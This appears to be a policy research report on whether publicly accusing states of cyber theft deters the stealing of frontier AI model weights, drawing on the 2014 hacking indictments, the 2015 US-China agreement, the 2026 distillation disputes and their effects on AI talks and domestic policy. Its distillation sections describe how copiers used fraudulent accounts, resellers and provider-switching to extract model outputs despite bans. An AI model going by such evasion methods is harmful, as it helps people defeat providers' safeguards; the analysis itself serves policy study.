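Naming and shaming means publicly accusing a thief in order to penalize it and discourage another theft. A government can do this even if it doesn't want to respond with sanctions or cyberattacks. American officials have publicly accused Chinese military hackers since 2014, and they accused Chinese AI companies in 2026. These accusations have probably made some hackers more selective and more careful, mostly when they came with a credible threat of further punishment. There is much less reason to think they would deter the theft of something as valuable as a frontier model.

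### How an accusation might deter

The usual theory is that naming and shaming deters by damaging the accused state's reputation. As *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) describes it, an accusation labels the conduct as deviant, the public and other states condemn it, and continuing it harms the accused more and more. This works only if other states agree that the conduct is wrong and the accused cares what they think.

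China has accepted the American distinction between ordinary spying and commercial theft in a deal with the United States and similar ones with Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, but these deals may not cover stolen weights. Frontier models have both civilian and military uses, and Segal and Laskai point out in *A New Old Threat* that attacks on companies with such dual-use technology might fall outside the deals.

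An accusation can also threaten individuals if prosecutors can name them, prove the case with evidence they are willing to show in court, and have them arrested. Hinck and Maurer counted 24 American cases since 2014 against 93 foreigners with known or suspected state links, for hacking or online influence operations. Only 6% of the 93 had been arrested.

The legal risk is much greater for people who travel for work than for hackers who never leave China. In 2018 Belgium extradited a senior Chinese intelligence official to the United States to stand trial over stolen aviation secrets, according to SecurityWeek. The same year, American prosecutors charged Russian officers who had traveled abroad to hack targets from close by. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, said these officers would no longer be able to do that work, according to C4ISRNET's *Is the US legal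 system an effective cyber deterrent?*

An employee of an American AI company has much more to lose from exposure. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, who had taken confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips, while working at the company. Ding was the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, according to Toner's (2026) *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. If a state needs an insider to steal the weights, publicizing prosecutions may deter the insider even if it does not deter the state.

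Allies can add weight to an accusation if the evidence convinces them and they are willing to annoy the accused. In December 2018, when the United States charged two members of APT10, a hacking group it tied to China's Ministry of State Security, at least seven other countries issued statements. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Documents and Resources Related to December 20, 2018 Press Conference* (2018) lists Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Finland, Sweden and Denmark. Statements commit allies to little, though, and when Hinck and Maurer wrote, they could find no ally that had publicly brought its own charges alleging that a state was behind a hack.

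Exposing a group's tools can force it to replace them. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye, describes a Chinese group that replaced tools after a report exposed one of its most common ones in late 2014. Some of the replacements were harder to detect, and the group kept using some of the tools the report had exposed. Another group changed nothing for two years while it broke into chemical companies in three countries. So exposure can slow a thief down, but it also requires the accuser to reveal something about how it caught the thief.

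Naming and shaming works better as a deterrent if the accused expects punishment to follow. OODA Loop's *Hacking Blame Games Don't Work* (2024) quotes James Lewis, a longtime cyber policy analyst, on the problem: "You know it's them, and they know you're not going to do anything".

An accusation without consequences may weaken deterrence. Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, argue that it reveals both poor defenses and an unwillingness to retaliate. They worry mainly about how other states will interpret this. Secret retaliation doesn't deter those states, because they can't see it. If Washington announced that China had taken a leading model's weights and then did little, Russia and North Korea would learn that such a theft was possible and would bring little punishment.

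Silence can also create this problem. Hinck and Maurer note that once a government routinely charges state hackers, a case without charges can look like permission. This applies only if the thief knows that the victim has noticed the theft.

### The 2014 indictment and the 2015 agreement

The best test of whether naming and shaming deters theft began on May 19, 2014, when the United States charged five officers of Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists 31 counts and six victims, including the nuclear company Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and a labor union. These were the first American criminal charges against known state actors for hacking. According to the indictment, the officers had taken pipe designs for nuclear plants, a solar company's production costs, and emails about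 trade disputes. Tandon (2014) reported in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* that China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues.

A more painful threat came the next year, when the Obama administration considered sanctions over stolen trade secrets. A week before Xi's visit in September 2015, Obama told American business leaders that the measures would "put significant strains on the bilateral relationship" if China did not resolve the problem. Segal and Laskai write that sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first Washington summit, so Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate. On September 25, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage.

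FireEye then examined whether Chinese hacking had changed. It reviewed activity from early 2013 to mid-2016 by 72 groups that it believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. It drew on observations of its customers' networks and its investigations of break-ins, and counted an intrusion when a group entered a victim's network from outside. It found 262 intrusions, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries.

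At the peak, more than 70 intrusions were active in a single month. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that that many were still active in April 2014, but fewer than five were in May 2016. Only 13 groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016, whereas FireEye was tracking 60 to 70 active Chinese groups in 2013.

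FireEye's numbers cover only its own customers. Its monthly totals add up to far more than 262, so they evidently count an intrusion once for every month it lasted. The totals would therefore fall if victims threw hackers out sooner, even if the number of break-ins stayed the same. The totals for the last few months are probably too low, because some victims had not yet noticed the intrusion.

Still, the fall is too large for these problems to fully explain it, and others saw it too. The heads of the NSA and the CIA both described a decline in 2016. In August, FireEye announced that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, and its executives blamed the downturn in Chinese activity, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016). FireEye sells protection against hackers, so it had no obvious reason to invent a downturn.

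### Why did the intrusions fall?

The agreement can't have caused most of the decline, because most of it happened before the agreement. FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, and the monthly count had already fallen to about ten by the start of September 2015. It dipped again just before Xi's visit.

The timing fits the indictment better and suggests that exposure alone had not been enough. In February 2013 Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, had publicly traced years of corporate theft to Unit 61398. There were about 60 active intrusions that month, and the number stayed high for more than a year, falling only after the US government brought charges. The comparison is imperfect because Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance came out in between and, in FireEye's view, temporarily weakened the US government's position. FireEye thinks the earlier exposure helped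 indirectly, by giving the government the political support to confront China.

Xi's domestic reforms are a serious rival explanation. Army units had been doing paid work on the side. According to the indictment, a state-owned company hired Unit 61398 to build a secret database of information on the steel industry, including American companies. Xi was cracking down on this kind of private business as part of a campaign against corruption. In February 2014, three months before the indictment, he put himself in charge of a new body overseeing internet security. The formal reorganization that brought the army's hackers under one command came only at the end of 2015, too late to explain the earlier fall, but the pressure on officers had begun well before then.

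Chinese hackers may also have become harder to catch. The army's hackers had carelessly checked their personal Facebook accounts through the same infrastructure they used for break-ins. Segal and Laskai write that China "just intended to stop getting caught." They suggest that Beijing was already planning to move this work from the army to more skilled operators at the Ministry of State Security, and used the agreement to get diplomatic credit for the move.

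Experts have struggled to settle on an answer. In November 2015 Lewis said the indictments had an "amazing effect in China". A year later he attributed China's restraint to Xi's efforts to modernize the army and reduce corruption. FireEye lists the reforms, the public exposure and the American pressure among the factors. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, also credited the threat of sanctions, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*.

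Accusations and threats most plausibly pushed Xi in a direction he already favored. Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, guessed that the ranks were told to keep stealing what was worth stealing, but less obviously. If he is right, this is discouraging for anyone guarding a frontier model, because such pressure removes the low-value thefts first and leaves thieves more time to prepare for the few that matter.

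### Did the theft resume?

By late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the agreement. C4ISRNET's *What happens when the US-China cyber agreement isn't working* (2018) reported that Rob Joyce of the NSA said Chinese behavior had eroded over the previous year and was "well beyond the bounds" of the deal. That December, when prosecutors announced the APT10 charges, the deputy attorney general said the alleged hacking violated China's 2015 commitment (U.S. Department of Justice, *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*).

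Joyce also said in the South China Morning Post that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since the agreement. By contrast, Goldsmith and Williams call the indictments a "magnificent failure" and note that some of the thefts in the 2017 and 2018 indictments took place after Xi's pledge. In 2020, Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers* repeated the conclusion that state-sponsored theft had not meaningfully diminished.

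Both views can be right if China was stealing less often but choosing better targets. APT10 broke into companies that manage other companies' computer systems and took hundreds of gigabytes of data from their customers. The number of intrusions is a poor measure of such losses. It would be an even worse measure of the harm from stolen weights, because the theft of one file from one developer could matter more than everything in FireEye's data.

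Segal and Laskai offer two reasons for the return of commercial hacking. China may never have meant to stop, or it may have stopped honoring the deal once tariffs and investment restrictions left it with little to gain from good behavior. If the second explanation is right, deterrence may have worked for a while, but it depended on China wanting to protect its relations with Washington and weakened as those relations got worse. The threat of sanctions behind the accusations also became weaker. At the end of 2018, Washington had still not sanctioned anyone in China for commercial hacking, and the treasury secretary had reportedly blocked such sanctions against those behind APT10 to protect trade talks.

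### The distillation accusations of 2026

The closest AI case is the dispute over Chinese companies' alleged distillation of American models. This table is based mainly on Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026); Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* and *White House draws new AI line on China*; and the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

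| 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Response announced or threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax (Google named no companies) | Account bans and technical defenses |
| April 23 | The White House science office | Unnamed groups, mostly in China | Sharing intelligence with American developers |
| July | Several senior officials | Moonshot, for copying Anthropic's Fable model | Sanctions and trade restrictions "on the table" |
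| September 8 | Three US security agencies | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI | Advice to American developers on detection and defense |

Anthropic gave the most detailed disclosure. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax alone accounted for more than 13 million of them. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites an outside estimate that the 16 million exchanges totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, DeepSeek used an estimated 6.4 billion tokens in one important stage of training R1, the model that made it famous in early 2025. Google described a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts.

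These figures depend on the American companies' own judgment of which traffic was distillation, and those companies compete with the ones they accused. Outsiders also cannot easily check how much the copying helped. Toner told the Senate that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but is probably not the main reason they keep up.

The state's role is also in dispute. The September advisory says the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than that Beijing ordered or ran the campaigns. CNAS notes that three companies appeared to use similar methods and takes this as a sign of possible coordination, but they may just have bought access from the same resellers.

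China has defended distilling American models more than it has denied it. Chinese officials described distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters (2026) in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*. This defense has some merit, because American developers routinely distill their own models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who signed the April memo, called legitimate distillation vital and objected only to large-scale, covert copying. A government that had stolen another country's weights could not defend the theft as standard technique, and would more likely deny it, as Chinese officials denied hacking when Mandiant exposed Unit 61398 in 2013.

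### Did the copying stop?

At least one of the accused companies seems to have kept copying after it was named. Anthropic publicly named Moonshot in February. According to the September advisory, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Toner's April testimony still gave Claude 4.7 as Anthropic's example of a frontier model, so the copying of Fable 5 almost certainly came after the February accusation. The same reasoning applies to Z.AI, which the agencies say had taken billions of tokens of data from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Nobody had named Z.AI in February, but it almost certainly knew about the accusation.

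The evidence is less clear for DeepSeek and MiniMax, the other two companies that Anthropic named. Every episode that the agencies date for them took place before 2026. They may have stopped or hidden their traffic better since then, or the agencies may have held back newer evidence. The dates also aren't fully reliable. According to the advisory, DeepSeek was copying Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until late September of that year. Mistakes like this make it easy for the accused companies to dismiss the other claims.

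The form of the copying has changed. Early campaigns mostly extracted the step-by-step reasoning of American models, while later ones also used those models to write training problems, clean data and grade answers. Copiers spread their requests over several providers and switched automatically when one blocked them. These changes look like reactions to account bans and new models, and there is little sign that shame contributed to them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. One Chinese reseller of access to American models lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary business expenses.

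Just Security's explanation is that copiers expected to gain a lot and lose almost nothing. By July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was threatening sanctions and a place on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American technology. But Z.AI, then called Zhipu, had been on that list since January 2025 for helping to modernize the Chinese military, and this evidently didn't keep it from copying American models. One reason is that the rules don't treat answering a query over the internet as an export, as CNAS explains. Another may be that Z.AI had no reason to think stopping would get it off the list, since it hadn't been listed for distillation.

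It is too early to judge the September advisory, and there is little public evidence about conduct since then. The distillation dispute is also only partly relevant to weight theft. Companies with foreign customers and investors should be easier to shame than an intelligence service, so the failure to stop Moonshot is a bad sign for deterring state theft this way. But weight theft is more clearly illegal than distillation, so governments might back an accusation of it with heavier penalties.

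### When one theft is enough

The threat of being named deters a theft only if the expected harm to the thief exceeds the value of the theft. Suppose a stolen model is worth $500 million to a state, and the state sees a 50% chance that the victim will catch it and name it publicly. Being named would then have to do the state more than $1 billion in harm to deter the theft. The numbers are invented, but a $500 million gain is plausible, given what a leading model costs to train and what it might be worth to a military.

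Shaming deters only to the extent that a new accusation adds to the shame a state already faces. American officials have accused China of theft so often that one more accusation may change few opinions of the country. Hinck and Maurer expect charges to lose force as they accumulate, especially against states that dismiss criticism.

Timing also favors the thief, because public pressure comes after the theft. The officers in the 2014 indictment had allegedly been stealing for eight years, and China could respond to the pressure by having them steal less. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once, and no later restraint or apology can undo that. Distillation is closer to the continuing theft alleged in 2014, since the copier has to keep querying the model and the result remains imperfect. British and American government evaluators found that Kimi K3's hacking abilities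 were well below those of other frontier models, whereas a thief with Fable's weights would have had all of Fable's abilities.

Accusing a state is also slow. Prosecutors didn't charge the Russian officers behind the 2016 election hacks until the summer of 2018, and a stolen frontier model would be obsolete after two years. Officials can name a state much sooner if they rely on intelligence they don't publish, but then other governments have to take their word for it.

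### Deterring the next attempt

The case for accusation is stronger when the thief needs to steal again. A stolen model soon becomes dated, so a state that relies on theft to stay near the frontier has to steal repeatedly. Each new theft is worth only the improvement over the copy it already has. If the victim has meanwhile tightened its security, a fairly modest threat of punishment might be enough to deter the next theft. Deterrence is weakest for the models that developers most want to protect, because a stolen model that greatly speeds up the thief's own research may leave it with no need for another.

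Publicity may help more by warning defenders than by deterring thieves. Hinck and Maurer note that the technical details in an indictment help other companies recognize the same hackers. The agencies' September advisory listed three immediate steps, all for American developers: looking for suspicious accounts, subtly altering the answers they give suspected copiers, and sharing what they find. A frontier developer that learns how a rival lost its weights has a strong reason to check its own systems.

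Officials could do much of this without telling the public. The White House promised in April to share intelligence with AI companies, and only a handful of them have frontier weights that could be stolen. CNAS cautions that few AI companies have staff with security clearances or secure rooms for classified material, so officials would have to remove the classified details before sending the intelligence to those five or six companies. Smaller suppliers that hold sensitive data would be harder to reach this way.

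Naming a foreign state can also spare the victim blame it deserves. Hinck and Maurer observe that companies often like to reveal that a state was behind a breach, because doing so shifts attention from their own security to what the government should do to protect them. A developer that had ignored warnings would have a strong incentive to describe the thief as unstoppable.

Finally, a government can threaten to expose a theft before doing so. In 2015 Xi wanted to avoid a humiliating announcement on the eve of his visit, and Obama got an agreement while sanctions were only a threat. A victim of weight theft could likewise tell Beijing privately that it knows about the theft and that another attempt will bring both exposure and penalties. Once the theft is public, the victim can only threaten penalties. But Beijing may expect the story to leak whatever it does, which would weaken the private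 threat.

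## Effects of public espionage disputes on US-China technology talks

Through talks, the United States and China could agree to limit dangerous AI development, warn each other of accidents or check on each other's work. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals facing intermediate risk keep pacing only if each would soon find out that the other had stopped, and governments can hardly arrange that without talking. Each side also learns about the other through talks. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials think AI safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government that had just lost a model to theft would especially want that insight.

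Publicly accusing China of theft could end these talks, or it could give Washington leverage in them. Both have happened before.

| Dispute | Channel affected | Length of interruption | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox Report, 1999 | Exchanges between nuclear weapons laboratories | Never resumed in their old form | Civilian nuclear cooperation from 2004 |
| Indictment of army hackers, 2014 | Cyber working group | Never resumed | A more senior dialogue from December 2015 |
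| Threat of sanctions, 2015 | None | – | The September 2015 agreement and the new dialogue |
| Balloon, 2023 | The secretary of state's visit to Beijing | Four and a half months | The postponed visit, in June 2023 |
| Distillation, 2026 | None so far | – | An AI dialogue and an incident channel |

### The nuclear laboratories and the Cox Report

In the mid-1990s, scientists from the three American nuclear weapons laboratories began working with their Chinese counterparts on arms control. They studied how to verify agreements and how to protect nuclear material from theft, and in July 1998 they demonstrated a protection system at an institute in Beijing.

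In May 1999, a congressional committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information on seven American warheads. The exchanges ended that year. The report was probably not the only reason, because American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade less than three weeks before the report's publication. China responded to the bombing by suspending arms control and nonproliferation talks, among other contacts.

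An espionage scandal was still especially dangerous for these exchanges, because secrets might have leaked through meetings between weapons scientists. Official cooperation on protecting nuclear material resumed only in 2004, through the US Department of Energy and China's civilian nuclear authority. The two countries lost about five years of work on securing nuclear material, which had little to do with the alleged theft.

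Technical talks on AI have the same weakness. If China had just stolen a leading model, members of Congress would ask why American experts were explaining to Chinese officials how to test one. An emergency phone line would be easier to defend politically, but it would be much less useful to either side for verifying a limit on AI development.

### The cyber working group and the 2015 agreement

One public accusation helped create the cyber working group and another ended it. In March 2013, a month after Mandiant exposed Unit 61398, Obama's national security adviser publicly called on China to investigate the hacking and discuss rules for cyberspace. The two governments announced the group in April. By its first meeting in July, Snowden's leaks had given Chinese officials many complaints of their own.

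China suspended the cyber working group in May 2014, as soon as the United States charged the five Chinese army officers. China gave up little by retaliating this way, because the United States had wanted the group more than China had. The United States asked China to revive it that summer, without success. For 16 months after the suspension, the two governments had no regular forum devoted to hacking, although they could still raise it at other meetings.

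The threat of sanctions in 2015 led to a better forum for talks. The threat first became public through a leak, when The Washington Post reported on August 30 that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions. Xi's envoy, Meng Jianzhu, was in Washington from September 9 to 12 and met the national security adviser and the heads of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. Obama gave his warning to business leaders on September 16, after Meng had left, which means much of the bargaining had already taken place in private.

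Besides the pledge on commercial theft, the agreement committed each government to respond to the other's requests for help with hacking cases. It also created a hotline for stalled cases and a dialogue between senior officials, who were to meet twice a year. They first met on December 1, 2015. In 2017, the first Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a broader one, which soon lapsed.

The same dispute thus ended one set of talks and led to another. The indictment had already punished China as far as it could, so Chinese officials had nothing to gain by staying in the working group. But China could still avoid the sanctions, and Xi did not want them to disrupt his visit. The indictment had probably also made the threat of sanctions more believable, so it may have contributed to the agreement even though it ended the working group.

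### The balloon that people could see

On January 28, 2023, a Chinese surveillance balloon entered American airspace over Alaska. It crossed Canada and was over Montana by February 1, when people on the ground photographed it. That evening, Secretary of State Antony Blinken privately protested to a senior Chinese diplomat in Washington. The Pentagon told the public about the balloon on February 2. China expressed regret the next day and said the craft was a civilian airship that had drifted off course. Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing hours before he was due to leave, and an American fighter shot the balloon down on February 4.

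China's tone then hardened, and its defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart. China had already cut several military contacts in August 2022 over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, so the balloon did not cause the wider break in those contacts. Blinken met China's top diplomat in Munich two weeks after the shootdown but did not get to Beijing until June.

American officials said that similar balloons had briefly crossed the continental United States at least three times during Trump's first term and once early in Biden's. No American official cancelled a trip because of those flights. However, the general in charge of North American air defense said that his command had not detected them at the time, and intelligence agencies identified them only later. Officials could not have reacted to flights they didn't know about, so the lack of cancellations is weak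 evidence that they would have responded quietly to a balloon that they knew about but the public did not.

The first days of the 2023 balloon flight are a better comparison, because officials knew about the balloon but the public did not, and Blinken's trip was still scheduled. A former senior official later told NBC News that the plan had been to study the balloon, let it pass and never tell anyone. Secrecy might not have prevented a shootdown, since Biden asked for military options before the public knew, but it would probably have allowed the trip to go ahead.

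A government would have more freedom to keep a theft of AI weights secret than the US had with the 2023 Chinese surveillance balloon, which people could photograph from the ground. But if the story leaked later, officials would have to explain both the theft and their silence about it.

As the United States and China repaired relations after the balloon incident, they eventually took up AI. In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on it, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. A second round had still not taken place a year after it was due, but in November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

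### The distillation dispute and the AI talks of 2026

The White House science office released its memo on distillation in April 2026, a month before Trump was due in Beijing, and Axios warned that it could complicate the visit. The next day, the State Department told its diplomats around the world to raise the issue with foreign governments, according to a cable described in an introduction to Xiao's *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*. The visit still went ahead, and at the May summit the two governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety.

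At private meetings in Chengdu that July, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a republished Reuters report. The Chinese side defended distillation and said it was open to acting in cases of actual theft, but it made no concrete commitments. A single American official gave this account of the Chinese reply.

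The argument became public again within weeks. After Washington threatened sanctions, China's commerce ministry said on July 27 that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). Beijing also called the American threats baseless (The Straits Times, *China accuses US AI firms of using its data*, 2026). China would find it harder to make such a countercharge about stolen weights, unless it had evidence that American spies had taken a Chinese model.

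Three US agencies then named six Chinese companies on September 8. Less than two weeks later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York, so public accusations do not reliably end talks. The Chinese commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* identifies He and Bessent as the leads.

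Trump did not expect much from Xi's visit to Washington. Earlier that week, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

### Which channels are open in December 2026

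The main channel is the dialogue that the White House calls the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and that China's State Council calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which describe the dialogue's subject as risks and benefits. Neither description mentions distillation or theft.

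Before the presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi told Trump that the countries should coordinate to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to the official summary in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which announces no results from the dialogue. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders favored "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

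The two governments have agreed to the incident channel but have explained little about how it would work. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments also have not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

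Bessent wants each side to use the channel to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. A secret theft would make these warnings awkward. If a stolen American model caused an accident in a Chinese laboratory, China might have to admit the theft to report the accident fully. If the American developer found a dangerous flaw in the model after the theft, warning China would reveal that Washington knew who had the copy. These warnings would be easier to give once both governments had acknowledged the theft, even privately.

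The presidents also expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami this month, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Their Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite new American limits on AI chips, announced three days earlier, and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. It is too early to tell whether the Miami meeting will go as smoothly after reports on December 4 that hackers with suspected ties to China had breached CIA and FBI networks.

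### Do accusations wreck talks or force the subject onto the agenda?

Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, accepts part of both views. She argues in an April article that treating AI as a security contest makes cooperation harder and dialogue on subjects such as military AI more urgent. She is responding to American pressure on China and has an interest in presenting it as counterproductive, but the past disputes support both of her points.

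The evidence that accusations wreck cooperation is strongest for technical work between specialists. The laboratory exchanges and the cyber working group had no powerful defenders, and neither resumed in its original form. Meetings between leaders recovered faster because both governments needed them for other purposes. An accusation of weight theft would therefore probably harm exchanges about testing and verification most, and these matter more for slowing the race than another summit.

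The evidence that accusations force a subject onto the agenda is mixed. Public pressure helped start the cyber working group in 2013 and produce the agreement in 2015. In 2026, the memo may be why Commerce officials raised distillation in Chengdu, but it doesn't seem to be why the presidents created an AI dialogue. They had other reasons, including worry about what the technology could do, and the dialogue's stated subject doesn't include the American complaint.

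The distillation accusations were also easier for China to tolerate than an accusation of state theft would be, because they were mainly about companies. If Washington said that Chinese intelligence had stolen a model's weights, it would be accusing Xi's government itself, which would then find it harder to keep talking while treating the dispute as a commercial matter.

Trade probably protected the talks too. Bessent and He lead both the trade and the AI discussions, and each government wants to keep a trade truce that runs until January 10, 2027, so both have a reason to contain a dispute over stolen weights. But if the dispute led to sanctions and the truce collapsed, the AI talks could collapse with it. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts already see the improvement in relations as vulnerable to the new chip limits and an unfinished tariff deal.

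An accusation also had little to disrupt in the 2026 talks, because neither country had agreed to slow down, open its laboratories or accept limits on its models. Revealing a theft after they had made such commitments could do much more damage.

### Protesting privately first

A private protest lets the accused government change its behavior without appearing to give in. In 2015, China knew what penalty it faced and wanted the matter settled before Xi's visit. The protest in Chengdu came after the public memo and seems to have lacked both a clear penalty and a deadline. It produced a polite answer but no commitment.

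The balloon incident shows that a private protest may not stay private for long. The Pentagon publicly disclosed the balloon a day after Blinken complained to China, and by the time China expressed regret, American politicians were already demanding a response. After a weight theft, officials would do better to settle their demands before approaching Beijing, because a leak could make the dispute public at any moment.

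If US officials raised the theft privately, they would need to ask for something China could still do. China couldn't convincingly return the weights, because nobody could check that it had deleted every copy. It could promise to keep the model from other groups, report accidents with it, or stop further thefts. Washington could only partly verify some of these promises, but a private request would at least give the incident channel a purpose that both governments understood. If Washington made a public accusation first, China would probably deny having the model, and its officials would then find it much harder to discuss how to handle it safely.

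## How a foreign espionage shock changes domestic AI policy

Publicly accusing China of stealing a frontier model could also change how Congress votes on AI. Members may support security rules they had thought too costly. They may also turn against safety rules that slow American developers, because any delay would now seem to help China. Revealing a theft could therefore give the leading developers more or less room to be careful, depending on which measures pass.

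### How officials turn an issue into an emergency

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe a process they call securitization. A speaker, usually someone with authority, declares that something threatens the survival of the nation or something else the audience values. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can justify exceptional measures that people would otherwise resist, such as secrecy, detention or skipping the usual procedures.

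The declaration is only a "securitizing move" until the audience accepts it, and only then does the issue count as securitized. Buzan and his co-authors require that enough people accept the threat to make exceptional measures possible, even if none follow. The threat may be real or imaginary, and in either case they generally prefer to return the issue to ordinary politics, where people can argue about trade-offs.

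Politicians call many things threats, so it is easy to see securitization where there is none. Good evidence that a theft had caused it would be a measure that broke with normal practice, that former opponents stopped resisting, and that had little chance before the theft became public. A measure already moving through Congress, or one whose sponsors gave other reasons for it, would be weaker evidence.

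### What Congress did after the Cox Report

The response to the Cox Report of 1999 comes close to this standard. All nine members of the committee, five Republicans and four Democrats, endorsed the report's finding that China had stolen warhead designs. On October 5, less than five months after the public version appeared, President Bill Clinton signed a defense law that reorganized the nuclear weapons program, expanded lie-detector tests and restricted foreign visitors to the laboratories.

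The law moved the laboratories into a new agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is partly independent of the rest of the Energy Department. People had complained for years about how the department ran the laboratories, and the scandal mostly got Congress to act on those complaints. Clinton accepted the agency reluctantly and at first told his energy secretary to run it himself, which defeated much of the purpose of making it independent. In 2014 a panel appointed by Congress concluded that the reform had failed.

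The lie-detector tests were more unusual, and many laboratory scientists resented them. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council worked through an example with 10 spies among 10,000 employees. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. The council advised against relying on such tests to screen laboratory staff.

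The law required background reviews for visitors from a list of sensitive countries and paused their visits until security officials certified that the safeguards were adequate.

Congress ordered tighter controls on satellite exports in October 1998, seven months before the public report, although historians often add them to this list. Congress was responding to an allegation that two American companies had helped China improve its rockets while investigating failed launches. The rules led a European manufacturer to begin selling satellites without American parts, which China could launch. In 2013 Congress let the president relax the rules for most countries other than China.

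The most exceptional measure was the treatment of Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist born in Taiwan. He lost his job in March 1999, two days after The New York Times reported suspicions about an unnamed scientist there. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts, none of them for espionage, and the government held him for nine months, mostly in solitary confinement. Lee had copied a large amount of weapons code onto unsecured systems and tapes, so the security concern was real. But he pleaded guilty to only one count of mishandling information, and the judge apologized and said that officials had "embarrassed our entire nation". Two Asian American academic groups urged scientists to boycott jobs at the laboratories.

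US intelligence agencies had given a calmer assessment in April 1999, but it did little to slow the legislation. They judged that stolen information had probably sped up China's work on future weapons but had not yet led to any new deployed weapon.

### The China Initiative and the researchers it frightened

From November 2018 to February 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft, but prosecutors increasingly charged academics with hiding Chinese affiliations on grant applications and other forms. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases in December 2021, and only about a quarter included charges of economic espionage or trade secret theft. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

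Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of those surveyed, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The prosecutions can't fully account for these results, because the survey took place during the pandemic, when travel restrictions and hostility toward Asian Americans gave people other reasons to feel unwelcome.

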